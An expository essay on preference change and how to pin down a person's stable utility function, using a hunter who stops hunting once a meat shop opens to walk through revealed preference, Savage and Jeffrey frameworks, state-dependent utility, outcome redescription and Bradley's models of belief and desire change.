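# Preference change under changed circumstances and the search for a person's stable utility function

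## Utility functions and the hunter who gets a shop

Decision theorists, economists and philosophers call it "preference change" when a person comes to rank options differently than before. It is easy to confuse with a change in the person's situation, which can make someone act differently even though they want the same things. This makes it hard to write down what a person wants, since most of the evidence is behaviour, and behaviour shifts with circumstances.

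A man who hunts every day stops when a shop that sells meat opens near his home. He may only ever have wanted food, which the shop makes easier to get. Or hunger may have made hunting itself attractive to him, in which case the attraction is gone now that he can eat from the shop, but would return if he went hungry again. Or he may have lost the taste for hunting, and hunger would not bring it back. All three explanations fit everything he has done so far, but they have different implications for how he would feel about hunting if the shop closed and whether he would welcome a new rifle.

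### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the options or outcomes the person prefers. The numbers need not measure pleasure or any other mental state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.

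Suppose someone planning a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 7 and −4, because only the order matters. If the person instead preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff, no numbers would work, since Amsterdam's would have to be both lower and higher than Cardiff's. Such a person would also lose money by trading a ticket to Amsterdam for one to Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, and then paying a little to swap Cardiff for the original Amsterdam ticket.

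Numbers that only rank outcomes are no use for risky choices. Suppose one gamble offers even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by asking about lotteries. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and we adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, but the relative spacing is fixed. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and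 Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

This assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can describe anyone this way if their preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous, and independent. Continuity requires that, when B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two lotteries does not reverse their order. Real people often violate independence, and some philosophers doubt that they are wrong to do so.

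The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so comparing two people's utility numbers means nothing without further assumptions. The same seems true of one person at two dates. Utility functions fitted to the hunter last year and this year can show that he now ranks things differently, but not that hunting has dropped from 8 to 3 on a common scale.

Outside lotteries, people have to supply their own probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, use the case of a student who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a university would accept an application. Applying and getting in has utility 20, applying and being rejected has −10, and not applying has 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than 0, so the student should apply. If the student then hears that it is a bad year and lowers the estimate to 30 per cent,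 the expected utility of applying falls to 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, and the student should not apply, even though none of the utilities has changed.

### Choices or states of mind

Many economists have held that only a person's choices make it true that they prefer one thing to another. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to mental states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. Under this definition, which economists call revealed preference, someone strictly prefers X to Y if and only if they never choose Y over X when both are available.

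Before the shop opened, the hunter could hunt or go hungry, and he hunted. Afterwards he could also buy meat, and he did. A single ranking, with buying above hunting and hunting above hunger, fits all of these choices, so an observer who infers preferences from choices has no reason to report a change. But the choices are weak evidence that his preferences were stable, because he could not choose between hunting and buying until the shop opened. He would have made the same choices if his ranking of the two had reversed the week before it opened.

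Choices can also look inconsistent when a person's wants haven't changed. Suppose a guest chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home. The guest has learned something about the friend, so tea in that house is no longer the same option. If we treat it as the same option, the guest seems to have switched from preferring tea to preferring home merely because a new option appeared, which breaks the usual consistency conditions on choice.

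Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind that, together with beliefs, causes choices. Strohmaier and Messerli agree, mainly because they want preferences to explain behaviour. "He buys meat because he prefers to" explains nothing if "prefers" is only another word for his buying. People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as which prize a lottery brings them. Mentalists disagree about what kind of state a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes it to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes both this view and the idea that economics needs an explicit definition of preference.

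How we should view the hunter depends on what the description is for. The shopkeeper deciding how much meat to order can use the hunter's past purchases. Someone trying to work out what the hunter would want in a place with no shop and no game needs to know his reasons, which a list of his choices does not contain.

### Means, ends and lottery tickets

Hunting has instrumental value for a man so far as it leads to something else he values, such as dinner, and intrinsic value if he values it apart from what it leads to. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, express this distinction in terms from dynamic programming, a standard way to model decisions in computer science. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is in itself, and a transition function describes which acts lead to which outcomes. Opening a shop changes the transition function,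 but if the man only ever wanted food, his reward function need not change.

Means can turn into ends, though. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which rats repeatedly saw a visual cue just before they received sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill, which is known to put them off it. When the rats were later given a lever that produced the cue but no food, they pressed it repeatedly. They can hardly have wanted the cue as a route to a drink that had sickened them, so they had apparently come to value the cue itself. If people work similarly, a man who took up hunting to eat could, after enough years, want to hunt even when he has plenty of food. The fact that the man stopped when the shop opened is only weak evidence that he had no such desire, because he may like hunting but like his free mornings more.

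A related distinction separates derived preferences from fundamental ones. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a person who must choose between two lottery tickets and does not care which, but then learns that one of them has the winning number. The person's estimate of that ticket's chance of winning rises from 0.001 per cent to 99.999 per cent, and the person now clearly prefers it. This preference is derived because it follows from a preference for winning over losing, together with a belief about the tickets. A fundamental preference does not follow from another preference and beliefs in this way. For example, people pressed to say why they like the smell of old books better than a perfume soon run out of reasons and say that they just do.

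A fundamental preference can still change. An outgoing person who receives a letter with news of a death may lose all desire for company. The news changes the person directly, without any reasoning that parties no longer serve some deeper preference. Some preferences are also held for two reasons. A citizen may prefer democracy for its own sake and also because they believe it reduces corruption, and they would still prefer it if they lost that belief.

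If the hunter only ever wanted food, his preference for hunting over staying at home was derived from that want, and it ended once he had an easier source of meat. If he has lost his taste for hunting itself, a fundamental preference has changed. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker thought economics could explain behavior without assuming changes of this kind. Neither description fits well a man who likes hunting more the hungrier he is. His beliefs about hunting need not have changed, but it would be odd to say that he becomes a different sort of person after each meal.

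### Three meanings of "stable"

Whether the hungry man's preferences are stable depends on what has to stay the same. The strictest standard requires him to make the same choices whatever the circumstances. Hardly anyone meets it, and the hunter does not meet it under any of the three readings.

A weaker answer is the hunter's ranking of outcomes over time. If he has always preferred an easy dinner to a hard-won one, and a hard-won dinner to none, his ranking is stable even though he hunts one year and shops the next. The student who stopped wanting to apply also had a stable ranking.

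The weakest answer is the rule that generates his rankings. The LessWrong post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or who prefers oranges only after a week of apples. The ranking of the two fruits keeps changing while the pattern behind it stays the same. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, formalize a similar idea. A person's preferences depend on which reasons motivate the person and on a "weighing relation" that compares combinations of reasons. Preferences can change as different reasons come into play, while the weighing relation stays fixed. In this sense, the man whose liking for the hunt rises with his hunger follows a stable rule even though his ranking changes.

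Economists who measure the stability of preferences have to make the same distinction. *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment* (Harrison, Lau and Yoo, 2019) separates preferences that are unconditionally stable from preferences that are a stable function of a person's circumstances. *Lost in state space* (Andersen and colleagues, 2008), an earlier Danish study, found no general tendency for risk attitudes to rise or fall over 17 months, but they seemed to depend on the state of people's finances. A person who becomes more cautious after losing money may therefore be following the same rule as before.

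Averages can also hide changes in individuals. Harrison and colleagues found that the average Dane was averse to risk in both waves of their experiment. A fixed ranking would give a correlation of 1 between individuals' risk aversion in the two waves, but the correlation was only 0.36 when the researchers assumed expected utility, and 0.69 under a rival theory in which people also distort probabilities.

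One can nearly always find a stable rule for a person's preferences, because a rule with enough conditions fits any life. But a rule like "he likes hunting until the spring the shop opens, and not after" doesn't help us predict the effect of the next shop.

### Value learning and the landowner's sky

Since the 2010s, some of the interest in these questions has come from artificial intelligence research. Value learning is the attempt to build a machine that infers what people want and acts on it. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person pursues from their observed behaviour. Building such a machine requires some account of what it should learn, and the usual candidate is a utility function.

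Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a utility function is a poor candidate for a definition of human values. Sotala thinks other problems are worse than the familiar objection that people violate the axioms and so have no consistent utility function. Standard theory treats a preference as a black box that takes in the state of the person and the world and produces a decision, without showing the reasons for it. The theory therefore has no model of how values change and no way to extend them to circumstances the person has never met.

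Sotala's example of the latter is American property law. Landowners traditionally controlled their land and everything above it, without limit. Once there were aeroplanes, this rule would have made every flight across the country a trespass on thousands of properties. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala guesses that this seemed acceptable because landowners lost little of what they cared about, while everyone gained a new way to travel. A machine that had recorded only the preference for unlimited ownership of the space above one's land, and not why people valued ownership, could not have worked this out.

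The complaint is fair, but the problem of changing values is more serious than the landowner's case. That case is mainly an objection to utility functions defined over the wrong things. If the function instead assigns utility to quiet, privacy and the use of one's fields, the landowner's preference about airspace follows from those utilities and from beliefs about how a plane at altitude affects them, so it can change when planes arrive. But a better list of outcomes does not help a machine whose owner stops caring about something on the list. Sotala writes in a post on the blog xuenay that a utility function is "implicitly static". Sotala also warns of "value lock-in", where a machine learns one set of values and enforces it after people's values have changed. For example, a robot that studied the hunter in the year before the shop opened would keep waking him at dawn afterwards.

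Sotala proposes that values are concepts which people have come to associate with reward, and which carry good or bad feeling depending on context. This is at least compatible with the case of the hungry man, though Sotala concedes that the proposal is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions.

Someone who still wants to write down a utility function for the hunter has to work through several steps in order, because each relies on the ones before. A surprise in a late step may mean starting again.

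1. Choose the objects of utility. Hunting, meat, a full stomach and a morning in the woods are all candidates.
2. Diagnose the change. The man's options, his beliefs, his bodily state or his tastes may have shifted when the shop opened, or several of them at once.
3. Infer his preferences from what he does in more than one environment, since the days before the shop cannot separate a love of hunting from a need for food.
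4. Check for error. If he goes hunting the day after the shop opens, he may love it, or he may not have heard about the shop.
5. Decide which preferences count when they conflict, as when he has no wish to hunt but wishes that he did.
6. Act on the answer, knowing that help can itself change what he wants. A year of free meat at the door might finish off whatever taste for hunting he had left.

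## Choosing what the utility function is about

Suppose that being fed for the day is worth 10 to the hunter. The effort of a day's hunting subtracts 4 and the enjoyment adds 1, buying food subtracts 1, and staying home hungry is worth 0. Suppose also, for simplicity, that he always comes back with meat.

| What he does | Being fed | Effort or cost | Enjoyment | Total | When he can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
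| Hunt | 10 | −4 | 1 | 7 | Before and after the shop opens |
| Buy food | 10 | −1 | 0 | 9 | Only after |
| Stay at home hungry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Before and after |

Before the shop opens, hunting (7) beats resting (0), so he hunts. Once it opens, buying (9) beats hunting (7), so he buys. He values food, effort and enjoyment the same throughout.

Suppose an observer assigns utility to acts and records only whether the man goes hunting. In the first year, going is worth 7 and not going is worth 0. In the second year, not going is worth 9 because he now gets dinner anyway. The observer has to rewrite the function and would probably report that the man's preferences had changed. Listing "buy food" as a separate act helps for a while, since values of 7 for hunting, 9 for buying food and 0 for doing neither fit both years. But if the game disappears from the woods, hunting brings effort and some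 enjoyment but no dinner, for a total of −3, and the observer has to replace the 7. Someone who had assigned utility to being fed, to effort and to enjoyment could have calculated the −3 beforehand.

Note that adding up the columns is itself an assumption. It would be wrong if, for example, hunger made the hunt more enjoyable.

### From goods to whole histories

Economists commonly assign utility to bundles of goods, but people mostly want goods for what they can do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. The hunter would have paid well for a box of cartridges before the shop opened but not after, so the utility of cartridges has to fall even though he wants dinner as much as ever. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing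 Tastes*, gives the unsurprising example of someone whose willingness to trade ice cream for winter boots changes between January and July while prices and income stay the same. One solution is to model how a household turns goods into the things it wants, but those relations are hard to determine.

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks much of the disagreement about the objects of utility is verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, and they can do this by assuming that people value material goods in a fixed way, regardless of how they got them. Philosophers mostly use "utility function" for something that represents everything a person ultimately cares about, including politeness, fairness and regret. Someone who wants to know what the hunter wants needs the philosophers' kind of function.

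Outcomes such as being fed or being tired come closer to this, but the same physical outcome can be worth different amounts in different settings. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone choosing first from three pieces of cake takes the middle-sized one. When the plate holds only the small and middle-sized pieces, the same person takes the small one. If an outcome is just a piece of cake of a certain size, no ranking fits both choices. If it also includes how the piece compares with the others on the plate, the choices make sense, because the person is politely leaving the largest piece. The hunter might similarly enjoy hunting when his household depends on it but feel foolish doing it with a shop down the road, in which case "a day in the woods" is two different outcomes.

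People also care about how a day fits with other days. A man who has gone out on the first morning of every season for thirty years may want to keep the run going, and a list of one day's results leaves that out. We could instead assign utility to whole histories. Or, as Schwarz suggests, we could let the outcome of an act be a complete world, meaning everything that would be the case if the person chose the act. A complete world includes everything the man cares about. But no history happens twice, so his past choices are evidence about his future ones only if we assume that some differences between histories don't matter to him.

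Even a utility function over histories cannot account for every change in preference. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would come to prefer drinking. If he had one fixed ranking of histories, with "go in and stay sober" above "stay out", he could go in and not drink.

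### Savage and Jeffrey

The statistician Leonard Savage and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the two best-known frameworks for choice under uncertainty, which assign utility to different things.

Savage separates acts, states and consequences. A state is a way the world might be, such as one in which there is game in the woods. A consequence is what the person ends up with, and an act determines which consequence follows in each state. Consequences have utilities, while acts have only expected utilities.

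Suppose the shop has not opened yet and the hunter is no longer sure of finding game. Hunting gives him a utility of 7 with probability *p* and −3 otherwise, so its expected utility is 10*p* − 3, and he will hunt as long as *p* is above 0.3. If he hears that the deer have moved on and lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected utility of hunting falls from 5 to −1, and he stays at home. Savage's framework separates beliefs from utilities, which makes it easy to see that only his belief about the deer has changed.

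Strohmaier and Messerli think the framework is too restrictive for the study of preference change. It has no room for preferences between states, though the hunter might well want deer in the woods whether or not he ever shoots one. It also requires a consequence to have the same utility whatever act or state it comes from. If he values venison more because he shot it, we have to make "venison he shot himself" a separate consequence. Such redescription is often possible but can get unwieldy.

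Jeffrey assigns a number, called desirability, to propositions, which can describe acts, states or consequences alike. On a common interpretation, desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. It is an average over the ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each is given the proposition:

desirability(A) = Σ P(s | A) × desirability(A and s)

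Suppose the hunter thinks there is an even chance that the shop will be open tomorrow. If it is open he will buy, which is worth 9, and if it is closed he will hunt, which is worth 7, so his average prospect is 8. A logical truth tells him nothing new, so it leaves that average unchanged and gets desirability 0. On this scale, "the shop is open" has desirability 1 and "the shop is closed" has −1. If he then becomes 90 per cent sure that it will be open, his average prospect rises to 8.8, and the two desirabilities become 0.2 and −1.8. The gap between them is still 2, but both numbers have changed even though he wants exactly what he wanted before.

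Jeffrey's single function therefore mixes what a person wants with what the person believes, and separating the two takes extra work. I expect Savage's framework to be an easier place to start looking for the stable part, with Jeffrey's as the fallback for people who care about things that are not consequences of anything they do.

### When utility depends on the state

Savage's requirement that a consequence be worth the same in every state sometimes clearly fails. The economist Robert Aumann described such a case to Savage in a 1971 letter. A man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and someone offers him a choice between a bet that pays $100 if she survives and one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. He may take the first even if he thinks her chances are no better than even, because the money would mean little to him without her. His utility is state-dependent, meaning that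 it depends on the state of the world as well as on what he gets.

This makes it hard to infer utilities from choices. Suppose the hunter is indifferent between a dinner voucher valid only if the coming winter is hard and one valid only if it is mild. His indifference has at least two possible explanations.

| Explanation | Hard winter | Mild winter |
|---|---|---|
| Both winters are equally likely, and dinner is worth the same in each | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
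| A hard winter is unlikely, but dinner is worth more in one | 0.25 × 20 = 5 | 0.75 × 6⅔ = 5 |

The hunter's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so no choice among bets on the winter can distinguish the two explanations. In general, the ranking of bets stays the same if we multiply the utilities in each state by any positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the hunter comes to prefer the hard-winter voucher next year, he may expect worse weather, or he may have come to need dinner more when the weather is bad.

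Assuming state independence, as Savage does, means accepting the first explanation whether or not it is true. In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the economist Edi Karni objects that this assumption involves a substantial loss of generality.

Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, looks for choices that would separate probability from utility without assuming that utility is independent of the state. His example is a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds. The sailor may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or one that brings down the mast. Bets on these three states reveal only the products of probability and utility. But the sailor can also take on a volunteer crew, which makes dismasting less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast.

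Suppose swapping one bet for another would be worth exactly as much to the sailor with the crew as without it. Since the crew changes the odds of losing the mast, the swap must be worth as much when the mast comes down as when it holds. That puts the utilities in those two states on a common scale. The forecast does the same for storm and no storm, and once all three states share a scale, the bets reveal the probabilities. Drèze concedes that the method's conditions will often fail in practice. The method also assumes that hiring a crew does not change how much the sailor values money in each state.

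In a survey, Drèze and Aldo Rustichini suggest using hypothetical preferences instead. Another solution, from Tsakas's *Belief Identification by Proxy* (2026), is to add an event in which the person has no stake once the original state is settled. Bets on that event reveal how likely the person thinks it is in each state, and Tsakas shows that beliefs about the states themselves can then be worked out indirectly.

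Researchers who infer rewards from long sequences of behaviour face the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, without further restrictions, behaviour does not determine a unique combination of reward function, beliefs and discounting of the future. If we assume we know the reward, we can infer beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so where they serve is evidence of how they think the direction of a serve affects their chances. Conversely, if we assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, there are fewer unknowns when we infer what they want.

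Another common restriction fixes the reward of one act in every state, which the paper calls "far from innocuous". The hunter's payoff table similarly sets a hungry day at home to 0 both before and after the shop opens. If going hungry is worse when the neighbours are eating bought meat, the 0 cannot be right for both years.

### How much detail is too much

Once we add context to outcomes to make sense of the polite cake eater, it is hard to know how much to add. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle. We can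 remove it by splitting "home" into two outcomes, with staying at home without cowardice at the top of his ranking and staying at home as a coward at the bottom.

Filipović then describes an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. We can make Herb's preferences consistent in the same way, by distinguishing Fiat when the alternative is Renault from Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. This works for any circle of preferences, so without some limit on redescription, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

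It also makes everyone's utility function stable. Suppose the hunter really has lost his taste for hunting, so that a day of it, which used to be worth 1 to him because he enjoyed it, is now worth −5 because it bores him. If the date is part of the outcome, a single unchanging function can assign 1 to the earlier days and −5 to the later ones. Jacobs points out that we can do this even when we find no change in the man's circumstances, by assuming that some unobservable factor has changed.

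Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits a utility function of this kind, because we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in just that way. Accepting this is reasonable for a general account of how people should act on their goals, whatever those are, but it does not help much in finding out what a particular person's goals are.

Broome replies that we should count two outcomes as different only if a person could rationally prefer one to the other. Maurice has reason to care whether an evening at home is cowardly, so the two kinds of evening count as different outcomes. The date alone gives the hunter no reason to value a day in the woods differently, so days that differ only in date count as the same outcome.

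The rule is hard to apply in less obvious cases. Filipović imagines that Maurice would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. To decide whether that feeling justifies splitting the outcome, we need to know whether it makes the evening worse in a way that counts, which is nearly the same question.

Schwarz has a different objection. Someone might irrationally prefer one thing to another and pay to get it. Broome's rule requires their utility function to give both things the same number, so they seem to be acting against their own utilities when they are doing what they want. I find this persuasive when the aim is to describe a person. If the hunter refuses meat bought on a Friday and can give no reason, a utility function that ignores the day of purchase will misdescribe his choices.

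Of the rules they compare, Baccelli and Mongin prefer one that distinguishes outcomes only if the person has a preference between them. Such preferences can be hard to discover. We can ask the cake eater about politeness, but people may not be able to say how finely they divide up the outcomes of a complicated gamble.

Dietrich and List object that fine description demands too much of the person. If we explain every change of preference as new information about finely described outcomes, the person must already have had beliefs and preferences about all of those outcomes, including ones they had never thought of. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 outcomes, and twenty give more than a million. Learning also tends to rule out possibilities permanently, so it doesn't explain well why someone keeps switching back and forth. The objection is strongest if we think of preferences as states of mind.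 Someone who treats a utility function as a summary of choices need not suppose that the hunter has a million rankings in his head, but would still need an enormous number of observations to work out the rankings.

A practical way to build the hunter's utility function is to start with a few outcomes and split one in two only if he would give something up to get one version rather than the other, all else being equal. He would presumably pay for a lift to the woods, so effort belongs in the function. He would not pay to have his day's hunting fall on 1 May instead of 30 April, so the date can be left out.

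Herb might pass this part of the test, since he may well pay to have Fiat come up against Renault. So the distinction should also improve predictions of choices that we did not use to draw it, and we should be able to tell which side of it a case falls on before seeing what the person does. If two descriptions predict equally well, the simpler one is better.

With the numbers in the table, the hunter should go back to hunting once the cost of buying food rises above 3. If hunting now bores him, with a disutility of 5, a day of it is worth only 1, and he should keep buying food until the cost rises above 9. Raising the cost to 5 would therefore distinguish the two cases.

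## Finding out what changed

At least five things could have changed when the hunter began to buy his meat: what he knows, what he can get and at what price, the state of his body, his skills and habits, or his tastes. One way to find out is to close the shop and see whether he hunts again. If he went hunting the next morning, we would suspect that only his options had changed. A slow return to hunting would suggest that he was out of practice, and if he never hunted again, he might have lost the taste for it.

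This reversal test is a sensible place to start, but each of these results has more than one explanation.

| What changed | How it affects his numbers | What he probably does if the shop closes |
|---|---|---|
| Information | He expects different results from hunting, such as less game | Depends on what he now believes |
| Opportunities and prices | Buying, worth 9, becomes possible | Hunts at once |
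| Bodily state | Food, or the hunt itself, is worth more when he is hungry | Hunts once he is hungry enough |
| Skill or habit | After a long break, the effort costs him more than 4 | Starts late or hunts badly, then recovers |
| Taste | Enjoyment falls below 1 | Hunts less, or never |

### Closing the shop

With the shop gone, hunting is worth 7 and going hungry is worth 0, so a man whose tastes never changed goes back to hunting at once. But the bored man, whose enjoyment has fallen to −5, does too, since hunting is still worth 1 to him. The test would miss any loss of enjoyment smaller than 7.

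Raising the shop's prices gradually would distinguish the two men, as we saw. Another way is to take hunger and most of the effort out of the decision. Suppose a friend offers the hunter a lift to the woods and carries the gear, on a day when dinner is already in the oven. If the effort falls from 4 to 0.5, a man who still enjoys hunting gains 0.5 by going, while the bored man loses 5.5. The hunter might also go for the company, so the friend should test this by offering a walk without the rifles on another day.

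Closing the shop also makes him hungry, so it changes both his options and his bodily state. It is better to leave the shop open and vary his hunger, as experimenters do with animals. If he only wants food, hunger should send him to the shop sooner. If hunger makes hunting itself attractive, he will sometimes hunt even though the shop is open. Varying his hunger doesn't help with slower changes such as a bad knee, which makes hunting harder whether or not he has eaten.

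If the shop closes and he stays at home, we should check what he believes. He may think the deer have left, in which case seeing fresh tracks should get him hunting again. But the effect of some information is hard to reverse. Suppose the butcher told him, correctly, that the local boar carry parasites. He might never hunt boar again, however long the shop stays closed, and this would look as if he had lost his taste for hunting. We could check whether he had by seeing if he still hunts deer.

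If we record only whether he goes hunting, we can easily miss a loss of skill. Suppose two years off have raised the effort of a day's hunting from 4 to 8. Hunting is still worth 3, so he goes, but he needs more hours to get the same amount of meat and should improve over the following weeks. Economists call this kind of accumulated skill consumption capital. Habit might instead send him to the closed shop for the first few mornings. A slow return to hunting is weak evidence of either lost skill or habit, because a full freezer or a rumour that the shop was about to reopen would also delay him. A week with an experienced companion should help a man who is out of practice more than one who is living off his freezer.

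We mostly diagnose a change of taste by elimination. If he is hungry, fit, well informed and in practice, and still won't hunt, his tastes have probably changed. Direct evidence, such as his turning down the free lift, is better. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, first telling him the facts, then changing his options, then varying his hunger, and then giving him time to practise. One morning's choice is weak evidence, because people's choices vary from day to day for no lasting reason.

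### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examines Gary Becker's thesis that fixed tastes, which everyone shares, are enough to explain behaviour. Bradley compares three models of what can change when a person's preferences do. In classical conditioning, only the person's information changes. Jeffrey conditioning also allows changes in prior beliefs, and generalised conditioning allows changes in fundamental desires as well.

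In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) uses Jeffrey's desirabilities to give formulas that fit this scheme. Most of the paper is about changes in belief, which can alter preferences in two ways. News may make a good result of an act seem more likely, as when someone who learns that red wine protects the heart comes to prefer it to white. News may also make a background condition seem more likely. A parent who plans to take the children to the park after work and hears that it won't rain will be keener to leave early, though leaving early has no effect on the rain.

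The formulas can be applied to the earlier example of the hunter, before the shop has opened, when he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of game. Hunting is worth 7 to him with game and −3 without. If he also thinks he is as likely to go as not, whether or not there is game, his average prospect is 0.5 × 5 (hunting) + 0.5 × 0 (staying at home) = 2.5. We subtract this from everything to get desirabilities. Hunting gets 2.5 and staying at home gets −2.5. The news that there is game gets 1, and the news that there is none gets −4.

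We write *p* and *v* for his old probabilities and desirabilities, and *q* and *w* for his new ones. In classical conditioning he becomes certain of some proposition A, and for any proposition X:

q(X) = p(X | A)

w(X) = v(A and X) − v(A)

The second formula subtracts the value of A, which is no longer news, from the value of hearing both A and X. If he learns for certain that there is no game, the value of hunting goes from 2.5 to −5.5 − (−4) = −1.5 and the value of staying at home goes from −2.5 to −2.5 − (−4) = 1.5, so he now prefers to stay at home.

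Evidence is often less conclusive than that. He might find only old tracks and lower his probability that there is game from 0.8 to 0.2. Jeffrey conditioning handles this with a partition, a set of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Here the propositions are "there is game" and "there is no game".

q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X) − k, where k = Σ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

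*k* measures how much better the world has turned out to be than he expected. Here it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−4) = −3, so the world looks worse than he expected. The new desirability of hunting is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × (−5.5) + 3 = −0.5, and that of staying at home is −2.5 + 3 = 0.5. The desirability of game relative to no game has not changed.

Generalised conditioning drops that last restriction. The probabilities follow the same rule as before, but the desirabilities of the Aᵢ can take new values of their own, as long as their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is still 0:

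w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ | X)

Suppose his beliefs stay the same but hunting now bores him, so that his enjoyment drops from 1 to −5. The partition is now "he hunts" and "he stays at home", whose new desirabilities are −0.5 and 0.5. The formula then gives the other new desirabilities. For example, the desirability of hunting on a day with game falls to 4.5 + (−0.5) − 2.5 = 1.5.

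| | At first | Certainly no game (classical) | Probably no game (Jeffrey) | Hunting bores him (generalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Staying at home | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hunting, with game | 4.5 | – | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Staying at home, with game | −2.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The man who doubts that there is game and the man who is bored both prefer staying at home, and by the same amount. We can't tell them apart by watching them stay at home. But if we show each of them a herd of deer, the first man will value going hunting 7 more than staying at home, and the second only 1 more. We could measure this difference by how much trouble each man will go to in order to hunt.

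We have to know roughly where his desires changed before we can apply the formula, because the result depends on the partition we choose. If we had kept the partition into "game" and "no game" and changed how much he values each, his ranking of hunting and staying at home would have stayed the same, because he thinks game equally likely whether he hunts or not. With a fine enough partition, generalised conditioning can fit almost any new set of preferences, which is a reason to try the more restrictive models first.

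All three models assume that the person's conditional preferences given each Aᵢ stay the same, which Bradley calls rigidity. Someone who prefers white wine if the hosts serve fish, and red if they serve meat, should apply the relevant preference after phoning about the menu. Bradley proves, under some technical conditions, that if conditional preferences are rigid, the new preferences must come from the old by generalised conditioning. But rigidity can fail. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by treading on it may change in ways that the information alone would not explain. Beliefs about one's own acts are also a problem, since a hunter who doubts that there is game will also think it less likely that he will go. In the example, this would move the zero point but not the gap between hunting and staying at home.

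Bradley also shows that generalised conditioning is reversible as long as none of the probabilities in the partition falls to zero. A hunter who is 80 per cent sure that there is no game can change his mind when he sees a deer and return to exactly his old preferences. This weakens the earlier objection that learning can't explain why people switch back and forth. Learning can explain the switching when the evidence keeps changing, but not when someone switches without new evidence.

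### When tradition starts to matter

Some preference changes don't look much like learning. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2011) mention a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a workaholic whose priorities change after an illness. The businessman presumably already knew that planes crash and that charities need money. Dietrich and List suggest that in such cases different features of the options have come to motivate the person.

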